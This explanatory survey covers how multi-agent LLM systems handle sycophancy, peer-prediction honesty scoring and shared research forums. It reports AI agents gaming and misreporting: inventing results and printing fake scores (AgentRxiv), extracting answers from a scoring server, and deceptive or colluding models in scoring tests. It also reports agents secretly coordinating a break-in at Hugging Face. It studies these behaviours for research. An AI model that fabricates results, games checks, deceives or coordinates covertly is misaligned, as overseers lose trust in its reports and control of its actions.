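Agents tend to follow a label whether or not it points to the right answer. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six invented peers. Some peers had titles such as "team leader", and these all gave one answer while the rest gave another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the rate at which models switched to the titled peers' answer rose by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. The number of peers giving that answer rose too, so the titles don't explain the whole increase. But in another test, with the peers' answers held fixed, adding one title raised the rate of switching to a wrong answer from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly reduced the rate of switching to the right one.

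Labels can also lead agents to reject a peer that is right. When Soffer and colleagues gave a safety credential to a group of peers that all gave the same wrong answer, models switched to that answer 23.5% of the time, up from 13.3% without labels. Adding a peer that had no credential but gave the right answer raised the figure to 35.8%. Sycophancy labels might have a similar effect when the user is right. The agents that readily agree with the user would then be correct, but their labels could lead the others to reject their answer.

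### Other signals

No one appears to have independently replicated Kasprova and colleagues' experiment, but other researchers have tried different ways to tell agents whom to trust. In *Remember and Reweight*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) label peers by how often they were right in similar past debates. Each agent looks up several of these debates, and a debate counts for more if the peer's reply in it was similar to the peer's current reply. Suppose a peer was right in two debates, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, and wrong in a third, with a similarity of 0.6. Its score is (0.9 + 0.5)/(0.9 + 0.5 + 0.6), or 0.70. The program marks a peer as "high confidence" above 0.55 and "low confidence" below 0.45, and adds no label in between.

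In Jin and colleagues' study, opposing the user was not always correct, and the gains were much smaller than 10.5 points. Removing the labels lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 58.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78.0% to 76.8% for Qwen3-8B. On engineering questions that most Qwen2.5-7B agents initially got wrong, the labels cut harmful flips from 41.0% to 25.5% and left helpful ones almost unchanged. On economics questions of the same kind, they raised helpful flips from 7.5% to 17.2% and left harmful ones almost unchanged. So the labels seem to do more than make agents stubborn. But they require a record of which past answers were right, and the researchers took this from the answer keys of their test questions.

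Ranking agents by confidence requires no such record, but confidence is least reliable on questions that most agents get wrong. *SVR-MAD* (2026) ran six agents and tested how often the most confident one, by various measures, was right. On questions that at least four agents had answered correctly, the top-ranked agent was right 67 to 87% of the time. When only one of the six had the right answer, this fell to between 5 and 34%, compared with 17% for choosing an agent at random. The study proposes ranking agents by how often they keep their answers during debate, which was better at identifying correct agents on hard questions. Like a low sycophancy score, though, this measure can favor an agent that holds on to a mistake.

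Another system builds up agents' reputations without an answer key. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) score each answer partly by how many other agents support it and partly by a small model's check of it. Those scores determine how much each agent's vote counts on later questions. On competition maths problems, with no agents trying to cheat, the system reached 66.75% accuracy, 7.5 points above the best alternative. Its results on the other tasks were mixed. To keep copies of one model from raising one another's scores, the system limits their combined influence, but this doesn't help when different models share errors.

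## Can agents be scored for honesty when nobody knows the answer?

Agents can be scored for honesty without an answer key, to some extent. Peer prediction scores an agent's report by how much it helps to predict what other agents say. Under certain conditions, an agent then does best by reporting what it believes. That makes the method a suitable remedy for sycophancy in the strict sense, where a model's answer departs from its own better judgement. In experiments, these scores have identified models that researchers had told to deceive, and training one small model on the scores has made it much less sycophantic. Peer prediction can't detect a mistake that every agent sincerely makes.

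### Predicting peers instead of matching them

The simplest way to score agents without an answer key is to reward each one for agreeing with another. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) uses product reviews to show that this fails because it rewards conformity. Suppose half of all products are good and half are poor. Good products satisfy 85% of buyers and poor ones 45%, so 65% of buyers are satisfied overall. A dissatisfied buyer should suspect that the product is poor, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the website pays her for matching the next review, she can expect to earn more by claiming she was satisfied.

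In the remedy, which the journal *Management Science* published in 2005, the website uses her review to forecast the next one. Her score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the next buyer actually reports. If she honestly says that she was dissatisfied, the website forecasts a 54% chance of a satisfied buyer. If she lies, it forecasts 71%. She believes the true figure is 54%, so she can expect these scores:

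- honest review: 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69
- false review: 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75

Lying hurts her because, judged by her own beliefs, it makes the website's forecast worse. She doesn't have to do any of this arithmetic as long as she trusts the website to do it.

A newer version of the score subtracts what the forecast would have scored without the report, so it measures only what the report added. For example, a predictor might give a probability of 0.5 to the answer another agent actually gave, then revise that probability after reading the report.

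- An informative report raises it to 0.8 and scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47.
- An empty report leaves it at 0.5 and scores 0.
- A misleading report lowers it to 0.3 and scores ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51.

An agent scores little under this rule for repeating a popular answer. If the predictor already assigns the answer 8 a probability of 0.95, another agent's 8 can add at most ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, to the score. A rule that rewarded agreement would give that agent the full score.

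### When is honesty the best policy?

Honesty is an equilibrium in these schemes, which means that no agent can expect to gain by lying as long as the others are honest. The proof by Miller and colleagues relies on several conditions:

- Each thing an agent might observe must lead to a different forecast of its peers' reports.
- The agents and the program must start with the same expectations, such as how many products are good, and the program must know them.
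- An agent must have no information about its peers' reports beyond the observation it is reporting.

Sycophantic agents could easily break the last of these. Miller and colleagues discuss "Yes Men", employees who have their own view of a plan but also know what the boss is likely to think. No scoring rule can then extract just the employee's own view. A language model is in the same position if it solves the venue problem but recognises the trap its peer will fall into. If it can report only a number, it may score better with 8 than with 10. The suggested remedy is to ask separately what the boss or peer is likely to think.

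The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004, does ask separately. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns credit for being "surprisingly common", meaning more frequent than the respondents predicted. Its information score is

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. A second score rewards accurate predictions.

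Suppose 35 of 100 agents solve the venue problem correctly. They know the food charge is easy to miss, so they predict that only 30% of agents will answer 10. The other 65 answer 8 and predict that 10% will answer 10. The predicted share for 10 is about 15%, below the actual 35%, so the right answer scores 0.87. The predicted share for 8 is about 82%, above the actual 65%, so that answer scores −0.24 even though most agents gave it.

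Honest agents can expect higher scores because an agent's own view is evidence about what others think. An agent that believes the answer is 10 should expect that answer to be more common than the whole group predicts. The program no longer needs to know the agents' starting expectations, but those expectations must still be the same for every agent. The guarantee also holds only for very large groups, according to Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*.

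Neither scheme was designed for long written answers, because nobody could list all the possible answers in advance and assign each a probability. A language model can assign a probability to any written answer, because it assigns one to each next word. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) therefore uses a model to make the predictions, so respondents only have to write their reports.

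### Small models that catch larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the idea to evaluating and training language models. Several "participant" models answer a question. The program then takes them in pairs, with one as the source and the other as the target. A separate model, the expert, predicts the target's answer with and without seeing the source's. The source earns

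ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer)

and its total is the sum over all targets and experts. The expert first sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how they tend to respond. The program then makes it reproduce the target's actual answer, reasoning included, and records how probable the expert found those words.

A source can score well even when it disagrees with the target. Qiu and colleagues note that someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess where others will go wrong. In the venue problem, a source that answers 10 and adds that the food charge is easy to overlook might help the expert predict that a careless target will answer 8.

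When everyone shares the same expectations, honesty is provably an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium yields a higher score. When expectations differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts and their expectations come from the same population.

To test the scores, Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give false but convincing answers. These participants had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and the experts had 135 million to 7 billion. For comparison, the experts also acted as ordinary judges, marking each answer from 1 to 10. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as that gap grew.

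Qiu and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case without the informant's testimony, but a weak juror depends on it. Honest and lying informants are therefore easier to tell apart when the juror is weak, because honest testimony helps more and false testimony does more harm.

The trend also appeared when half of the participants were deceptive and when they came from different model families, which suggests that the scores did not just measure how similar an answer was to those of an honest majority. It appeared again with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

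The results were less consistent in a test with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model. Across 36 pairings of expert and participant, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions. The best result came from an expert larger than its participants.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions, told one of them to deceive, and used the 135-million-parameter expert to score the answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. It worked better than training on a judge's scores, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

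This result is impressive for such a small expert, but three of the four copies answering the questions were honest. The experiment shows that peer prediction can repair a damaged model, but the same training had little effect on ordinary models.

Detecting deception is also different from detecting error. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was right, for experts and judges of different sizes. The participants had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

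| Method | 135M | 360M | 0.5B | 1B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.16 |
| Judge | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score slightly higher than right ones. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that doesn't explain the change of sign. They advise developers to choose an expert by testing several on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs a small answer key.

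### Training a model not to flatter

Mytsyk and colleagues applied the Bayesian Truth Serum to sycophancy. They gave SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, true-or-false questions in which the user also stated an opinion. The model answered each question 64 times and each time also predicted what percentage of people would say "true". The program scored the 64 responses as if they came from a group of respondents, and training favoured the responses with higher scores.

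On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with that opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. This training used no answer key.

The method worked much less well on other models. Under the same ordinary prompt, the share of changed answers rose slightly for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. It fell by nine percentage points for Phi-3, but only after the researchers used the right answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on examples with known answers cut its sycophancy slightly more than the method did, to 1%, with about one-eightieth of the computation.

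It is also unclear why the method worked. The prediction score doesn't depend on which answer a response gives, yet training on it alone reduced sycophancy by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full score. Mytsyk and colleagues say their theory can't explain this. Robust BTS, a variant that guarantees an honest equilibrium even in small groups, brought no significant improvement. Peer Truth Serum, which rewards a response for matching a peer and rewards it more when the shared answer is rare, reduced sycophancy by 15 points. The researchers conjecture that the extra reward for rare answers, which an ordinary reward for agreement lacks, is responsible.

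### What if the agents settle on something else?

Honesty is one equilibrium, but there are others. Deliberati's *Information Elicitation Mechanisms*, an online introduction to these methods, gives the example of a group whose members always report "blue", whatever they see. Nobody gains by reporting anything else, because everyone expects everyone else to say "blue". However, a report that a predictor could have foreseen gives it no new information, so these agents all score zero. They would score higher if they were all honest.

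Agents could all report the opposite of what they believe and score exactly as well as if they were honest, because a predictor that accounts for the inversion can decode every report. Deliberati suggests that one participant known to be scrupulously honest may be enough to make the others expect honesty. Mytsyk and colleagues add that a trained model starts out close to honest, and that any mixture of honest and inverted answers scores lower than either alone. Training would therefore have to pass through lower scores to reach full inversion.

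Unanimity is a bigger problem in training. If all 64 responses give the same answer and predict it with certainty, they earn the same score, so training favours none of them and the model doesn't change. Two of the training runs by Mytsyk and colleagues collapsed onto a single answer.

Deceptive agents can also support one another. The equilibrium proofs cover only an agent that lies alone, so Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. An agent could generally raise its score with the smaller expert by switching to honesty, even when most of the others were lying.

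Miller and colleagues propose choosing the peer for each comparison at random, after all the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the pattern of reports looks suspicious. Random choice makes it harder for a few agents to coordinate, as it does with review rings, but it can't help much when most of the possible peers are telling the same lie.

### Sincere mistakes

Suppose four honest agents all overlook the food charge in the venue problem and answer 8. After reading one agent's working, the predictor raises its probability for another's answer from 0.5 to 0.8, so the first agent scores 0.47 for an honest but wrong answer. Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that in their theory, honest responses reflect the model's own belief, which may be wrong. Favouring surprisingly common answers can help a knowledgeable minority prevail, like the 35 agents who answered 10, but only if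 some agents know better.

Models share many mistakes. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling models was not consistently more accurate than using a single answer, even at 25 times the cost.

This probably weakens peer prediction more in some subjects than in others. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy, the correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, so higher scores went with lower accuracy. They suspect that models' expectations differ more outside the sciences. Shared misconceptions might also contribute, since a popular myth is easy to predict and can't be corrected by working through the steps. The scores work well in mathematics, but developers can often check answers there directly.

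## What happens when agents share results on a common forum?

Agents that can read one another's results have mostly done better research than agents working alone, because they can build on earlier findings and avoid repeating work. But the gains are often small. The most convincing results come from forums where an outside test scored the work, so agents didn't have to trust one another's claims. There is less evidence for forums that rely on agents criticizing one another.

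### How a forum works

Unlike a debate, which ends once the agents have dealt with one question, a forum keeps what its agents write, so others can use it days or weeks later. Suppose several agents are looking for instructions that make a small language model better at maths. One finds that telling the model to solve each problem twice raises its score from 70% to 72%, and posts a report with its code. A second agent searches the forum before starting its own work, finds the report, adds a step to the method and posts a score of 73%, citing the first agent. A third objects that the second tested its method on only 50 problems. Other agents vote for the reports or cite them, which moves the popular ones up the list that later agents see.

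This cycle can spread mistakes as well as discoveries. If the 73% was luck, every agent that cites the report without rerunning the code makes the result look better supported than it is.

Since 2025, researchers have built forums that cover different parts of the research cycle. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes the simplest, a shared archive of papers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a forum for nine Claude agents, with a server that scored their results. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), agents criticise one another's plans before running them. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025), agents review finished papers without knowing who wrote them. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) presents Research City, where agents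 compete for grants. Agents can also post and discuss research on Agent4Science, ClawInstitute and MoltJournal.

| Forum | What agents share | Who ranks or selects it | Check from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRxiv | Papers | A search program, by similarity to the query | Maths problems with an answer key; people checked the results |
| Anthropic's forum | Findings and code | A scoring server | Right answers held on the server |
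| AutoScientists | Plans, results and failures | Agents criticise plans; test scores decide what to keep | Test scores |
| Hypothesis Hunting | Papers and code | Agent reviewers and a judging agent | Experts rated some papers afterwards |
| Research City | Proposals and papers | Three judging agents | A person sets the topics; no outside review of papers yet |
| Agent4Science | Papers, reviews and comments | Agents, through reviews and debate | People can watch but not post |
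| ClawInstitute | Ideas, criticism and results | Agents, through criticism | Existing laboratory results, in one test |
| MoltJournal | Papers and reviews | Reviewers and editors | Anyone can download the record of decisions |

### Laboratories that read one another's papers

Each laboratory in *AgentRxiv* is a team of agents with roles such as PhD student, engineer and professor. The team reads earlier papers, runs experiments and writes its own paper. Schmidgall and Moor asked one laboratory to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to solve the 500 problems in the MATH-500 test. The laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, and before each one it read five of its own earlier papers and five from a public archive.

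The laboratory's best method solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 70.2% for GPT-4o mini without special instructions. When the laboratory could not read its earlier papers, its best score stalled at around 73.4 to 73.8%.

That comparison shows the value of memory rather than of peers, since the laboratory was reading its own work. To test sharing between laboratories, Schmidgall and Moor ran three at once on a common archive. These averaged 78.7%, while three laboratories that worked one at a time averaged 77.4%. The difference of about 1.3 points is six or seven problems out of 500, which could be due to chance.

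Sharing results saved time, as the three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers while a single laboratory needed 23. But the count appears to be per laboratory, so the three had written about 21 papers in total, nearly as many as the single one. By the end, the three had produced 120 papers for $280, while the single laboratory had produced 40 for $92. Their best method scored 79.8%, only 1.6 points more than the single laboratory's. Some of the extra money went on duplicated experiments, because laboratories working at the same time could not yet read one another's results.

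The single laboratory's winning method, which its agents called Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, has the model reason along several paths and combines them using signals of confidence. It closely resembles majority voting. Schmidgall and Moor say that the better methods had some novel elements but were mostly variations on existing ones. With GPT-4o mini, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging also raised the score on US medical exam questions from 74.9% to 81.6%. Across five models, though, it raised the average score on MATH-500 only from 82.3% to 83.3%, and slightly lowered the average on graduate-level science questions.

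Some of the papers contained invented results. When code failed, the agents' repair program sometimes deleted the part that mattered and left a placeholder, or wrote code that printed realistic scores without running any experiment. In one recurring case, the planned method needed a setting that the chosen model didn't support. The agents removed the setting, then wrote the paper as though the method had worked. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the scoring of draft reports encouraged this, since a draft that claims better results would probably score higher.

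To catch false results, the researchers had people check the code and output behind every accuracy figure they published. But other laboratories could read a paper as soon as its authors submitted it, so agents may have built on false results before anyone caught them.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

Anthropic's experiment gave agents a problem with a definite score. A weak model has to teach a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The aim is for the strong model to end up better than its teacher. If *w* is the teacher's accuracy, *s* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *a* is its accuracy after training by the new method, the score is

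performance gap recovered = (*a* − *w*)/(*s* − *w*)

For example, if the teacher gets 60% right, training on correct answers would give 80%, and the new method gives 75%, the method has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of the team spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The team then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work, each on a separate computer with a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. The agents could post findings to the forum, exchange code and submit predictions to a remote server, which held the right answers and returned a score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents had recovered 0.97 of the gap.

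The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' performance. They could submit as many predictions as they liked, so they chose methods based on scores from the same questions used to measure their success. Some agents tried many random starting points for training, kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next one.

A fairer test is whether the methods work on other tasks. Wen and colleagues tested two of them this way, allowing changes only to their settings. Anthropic reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking maths solutions and 0.47 on checking computer code, about twice the human baseline. The second recovered 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on code.

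The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but it improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points, within the margin of error. They suspect this was because they used a simple way of extracting the model's judgements. They also warn that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

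### What the server did and didn't prevent

The server scored methods on their predictions, regardless of how popular they were with other agents. An agent that read a confident post could run the code and submit the predictions itself instead of deferring to the author. This is a large advantage over the debates described earlier, in which agents could judge an answer only by its reasoning and its number of supporters.

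But the agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model use that answer. On the coding task, agents worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. Others ran the code to see whether it worked.

Some agents extracted correct answers from the server. An agent can submit a full set of predictions, change one of them and submit again. If the score rises, the new prediction is correct. Agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these exploits, and the agents found new ones after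 each fix.

The experiment doesn't measure how much the forum contributed, because agents shared results in every run. Wen and colleagues compared three ways of finding other agents' posts. Copying every post onto each agent's computer worked better than either of two remote search tools, because agents browsing the copies came across useful findings they wouldn't have known to search for.

### Why agents crowd into the same ideas

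Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment without giving the nine agents different starting points. The agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had, but much less than the agents with different starting points.

To measure the crowding, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into 11 families and calculated the entropy,

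*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of agents working on each family. Nine agents in nine different families have an entropy of 3.17 bits. Three groups of three have 1.58 bits, and nine agents in the same family have zero. Entropy stayed higher when the agents had different starting points.

The forum may not have caused this apparent conformity, since the agents that kept exploring had the same forum. When the researchers asked Claude to write a large pool of research ideas in advance, the pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 ideas written by language models were not duplicates. Copies of one model seem to converge mainly because they generate the same ideas, just as they make the same mistakes.

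A forum can reduce duplicated work by showing agents what others have already done. Liu and colleagues found evidence of this in an experiment on cancer data. Almost half the findings of agents that worked alone overlapped substantially, while the top 25 findings of agents with a shared archive contained no duplicates.

But a forum can also make crowding worse by drawing everyone to the current leader. Asaria and colleagues cite research finding that communities that share every result immediately tend to converge early, sometimes on a wrong answer. In Research City, agents present results at periodic conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead. The city also includes "mavericks", which propose risky work, "followers", which extend what has already succeeded, and "skeptics", which try to refute it. Assigning agents different directions,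 as Wen and colleagues did, is simpler and has better evidence.

### Criticism before the experiment

Gao and colleagues had agents criticise one another's plans before using computing time on them. A typical group had three analysts, which proposed experiments, and six agents that ran them, all built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents shared a record of the best program so far, every result and every dead end. If a team went about ten experiments without progress, the agents returned to discussion and could form new teams.

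As in Anthropic's experiment, a test score determined whether a change was an improvement. Criticism affected only what the agents tried. When a gain was small enough to be luck, they had to repeat the experiment before adopting the change.

On 24 biomedical tasks, the group's programs ranked above an average of 74.4% of the human entries on public leaderboards, compared with 66.1% for a single agent allowed the same amount of computing for experiments. The standard errors on these averages are six to seven points, so the difference is uncertain. In a test on training a small language model, the group needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took the single agent 65. Starting from a program it had already improved, the group found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100.

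The strongest result came from predicting how mutations affect a protein. The agents developed a method on one set of measurements, and the researchers then applied it unchanged to 217 sets. The average correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.700, compared with 0.657 for the best existing method. The improvement therefore extended beyond the data used to develop the method.

These comparisons match the number of experiments, but the group of agents read and wrote more text. They also don't show which part of the system helped, so Gao and colleagues removed parts of it on four tasks. The table compares the full system with a version in which agents shared results but could not comment on one another's work, and with agents that shared nothing. Higher scores are better in every row except the last.

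| Task and measure | Full system | Sharing without comments | No sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a drug blocks a heart channel (AUROC) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
| Predicting which cells signal to one another (odds ratio) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Predicting how strongly a drug binds to blood proteins (correlation) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Training a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

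Comments improved the result on all four tasks, most of all on blood proteins. Sharing without comments more than doubled the score on cell signalling, but on both drug tasks the agents did worse than if they had shared nothing. This may be because a common record leads all the agents to build on the same program, including its faults, unless one of them objects. But the figures come without margins of error, and the agents that shared nothing also had no teams, so sharing is not the only difference between the last two columns.

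This is nevertheless the best evidence that criticism on a forum can help. The criticism probably worked better here than in many debates because an experiment followed it. Critics could make the group miss an opportunity by rejecting a good plan, but their approval could not make a bad plan score well.

### Blind review and tournaments

In *Hypothesis Hunting*, Liu and colleagues gave 16 agents built on GPT-4o the genetic and medical records of patients with one of three types of cancer, and told them to find something new and important. No test score was available to settle arguments. The agents had different specialities and research styles, and could invite one another to collaborate. Every agent wrote a paper in each of 40 rounds.

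Two other agents with relevant expertise reviewed each paper. Authors and reviewers were anonymous to each other, which should reduce deference to well-known agents. The reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 on support, soundness, significance and originality. They could read the code but not run it. A separate judging agent then compared related papers in groups of four, a simpler tournament than the Elo contests described earlier. The top half of the papers entered the archive, where later papers could cite them and add to their authors' reputations.

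For comparison, the researchers ran agents with the same computing budget but no archive or collaborators. An expert rated the top 25 papers from each group and found the connected agents' papers more novel and higher in quality.

In one example, an agent extended another agent's finding about two genes in kidney cancer into a wider account of how the tumour cells die. Other researchers independently published part of the same account in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The overlap is encouraging, but the authors picked this example from hundreds of papers, and nobody has tested the agents' hypotheses in a laboratory.

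The comparison also removed the archive, the collaborations and the citations together. The isolated agents could not know when they were repeating one another, so the archive alone might account for much of the difference. It is unclear whether blind review contributed anything.

The judging agent gave higher marks to papers with collaborators, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that collaboration is valuable. However, the agents chose when to collaborate, so those that did may have been better researchers or had better ideas. The marks also came from another copy of the same model.

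### Social networks for AI scientists

Other forums are closer to social networks. On Agent4Science, a site from Chenhao Tan's laboratory at the University of Chicago, agents share papers, review them and argue about them. People choose each agent's personality and expertise but can't post. Claw Times, citing *Nature*, reports about 40,000 comments from more than 150 agents. According to the University of Chicago Data Science Institute, the reasoning behind the site is that science advances faster when researchers share findings and challenge one another's reasoning, but most AI research tools work alone.

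Copies of one model have less to learn from one another than human scientists do when they share results. The number of comments on a forum shows how active it is, but doesn't show whether the discussion improves anyone's conclusions.

Harvard researchers launched ClawInstitute in March 2026. The Zitnik Lab's *Claw Institute* (2026) describes it as a research exchange where agents publish ideas, challenge claims and build on one another's work. The agents can also use more than 1,000 scientific tools. *Kempner Researchers Create Social Network for “AI Scientists” to Collaborate* (John, 2026) reports an early test in which the agents proposed mutations to make a protein work better. The researchers revealed results from existing laboratory experiments in stages, and the agents used each batch to decide what to try next.

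Shanghua Gao, one of the project's leaders, argues that agents make mistakes they don't notice until others object, and then adjust. In the protein test, agents could also use the laboratory results to correct their mistakes. John describes improvement over successive rounds but no comparison with agents working alone, so the test doesn't show whether the discussion helped.

Ada Fang, the other leader, is more cautious. She warns that models tend to be alike and very agreeable, and says that "very similar people agreeing with each other in a room" don't produce great ideas. She says agents left to talk without direction produce nothing useful, and she thinks how to make groups of agents more productive is an unsolved problem.

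*AI Scientists Need a Social Network*, a SoTA Letters essay by William Bolton and Ben Williams, argues for such sites for a different reason, which is that agents could use them to share failures. Human researchers seldom publish failures, so others repeat them. Agents record everything they do in digital form and could share it with almost no effort. This argument doesn't depend on agents being good critics, and AutoScientists already applies it by keeping a registry of dead ends.

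Bolton and Williams also make a riskier proposal, that upvotes and counts of how often others build on a result could replace peer review. Reuse counts are informative if agents would notice that a result was false when they tried to use it, but agents can upvote a result without examining the evidence. Bolton and Williams acknowledge that these networks could fill with low-quality work and narrow the range of research, but suggest that rewards for exploring neglected topics could prevent groupthink. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes a larger forum where some agents publicly corrected their own claims.

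### Competing for grants

Asaria and colleagues argue that large populations of agents will organise themselves whether or not anyone plans it, so designers should decide how to organise them. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests turned a shared software cache into a secret message board. They used it to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and within days they had divided up the work and appointed coordinators.

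Research City organises its agents on the model of scientific funding. A human "mayor" announces a topic and a budget of computing time. A few hundred lead agents can each submit a proposal or explain in writing why the work isn't worth doing. Three judging agents score the proposals separately. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth the computing time, and the third whether it is bold enough. The best proposals receive grants, and each winner directs a group of around 100 agents. In total, about 10,000 agents have worked in the city.

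Two rules are relevant to sycophancy. Skeptics never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check, because critics can conform under pressure from peers. Asaria and colleagues cite the debates of Wynn and colleagues as evidence. Grants also go to proposals, so an agent that tests a claim keeps its funding even if the claim is false. Asaria and colleagues believe such rules work better than instructions. They cite simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion between agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban made no reliable difference.

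The first topic was how to train language models more efficiently. Several laboratories studied "growing" a large model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One found a small gain but asked in its paper whether the computing used to train the small model should count. Another laboratory then proposed to rebuild the experiment with that computing included, and reported that growing a model reached the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other laboratories tested the claim without exchanging messages and did not all agree, so the mayor has announced a new round of grants to resolve the disagreement.

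This disagreement led to more experiments, whereas a debate that had to end in a vote would have hidden it. But Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared the city with a simpler arrangement given the same computing time, and nobody outside the project has reviewed its papers.

They also report problems. One small call for proposals drew nearly 100, because agents can write them with so little effort. On a 100-point scale, the judge of boldness scored proposals about 12 points lower than the other two judges did, either because bold proposals were rare or because it was too harsh. In one project, an agent found another laboratory's experiment on the shared computers, mistook it for its own earlier work and cited the results.

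### Making agents pay for reviews

Any forum that depends on review has a problem when posts take little effort to write. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, says that reviewing a result takes several times more effort than producing it. An agent that can publish freely has no reason to review other agents' work.

MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam launched in November 2026, lets agents publish only after they have written reviews that an editor judges adequate, according to *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026). If an agent must write three reviews for each paper it publishes, for example, then 1,000 papers produce 3,000 reviews, so reviewing keeps up with writing. Where possible, each paper's reviewers come from different model families, which should make them less likely to share the author's mistakes.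 Software enforces the rules, and a public log records every submission, review and decision.

This gives agents a reason to review, but not necessarily to review well. An agent that wants to publish quickly will do the least work an editor accepts, and the editor may accept a fluent review that misses the main error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* raises a deeper objection, that peer review was meant to come after authors had checked their own work. If authors now produce more than they can check, adding reviewers doesn't restore that first check.

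Pratt (2026), in *Symposium*, proposes a forum that keeps a permanent record of papers and doesn't rank them. Agents can correct a paper only by publishing another one. Each argument must state its claim, scope and purpose, and agents may cite as evidence only what the original author declared to be evidence. Readers then decide how far to trust a claim for their own purposes, since a result that justifies a cheap experiment may not justify treating a patient.

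Agents have less to gain from pleasing their peers when there is no score to raise. A reader can also trace a popular claim back to the data and see whether ten citations rest on ten experiments or on one. But the software can check only that an agent has filled in the required fields, not that the entries are true.

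## Do agents' reviews and citations pick out the results that are true?

Agents' reviews are only a rough guide to which results are true. Different models tend to miss the same faults, so a large panel of reviewers is little better than a small one. Reviewers do much better when they can run an experiment's code instead of only reading the paper. Very little evidence exists on agents' citations, and none of it shows that agents cite true results more often than false ones.

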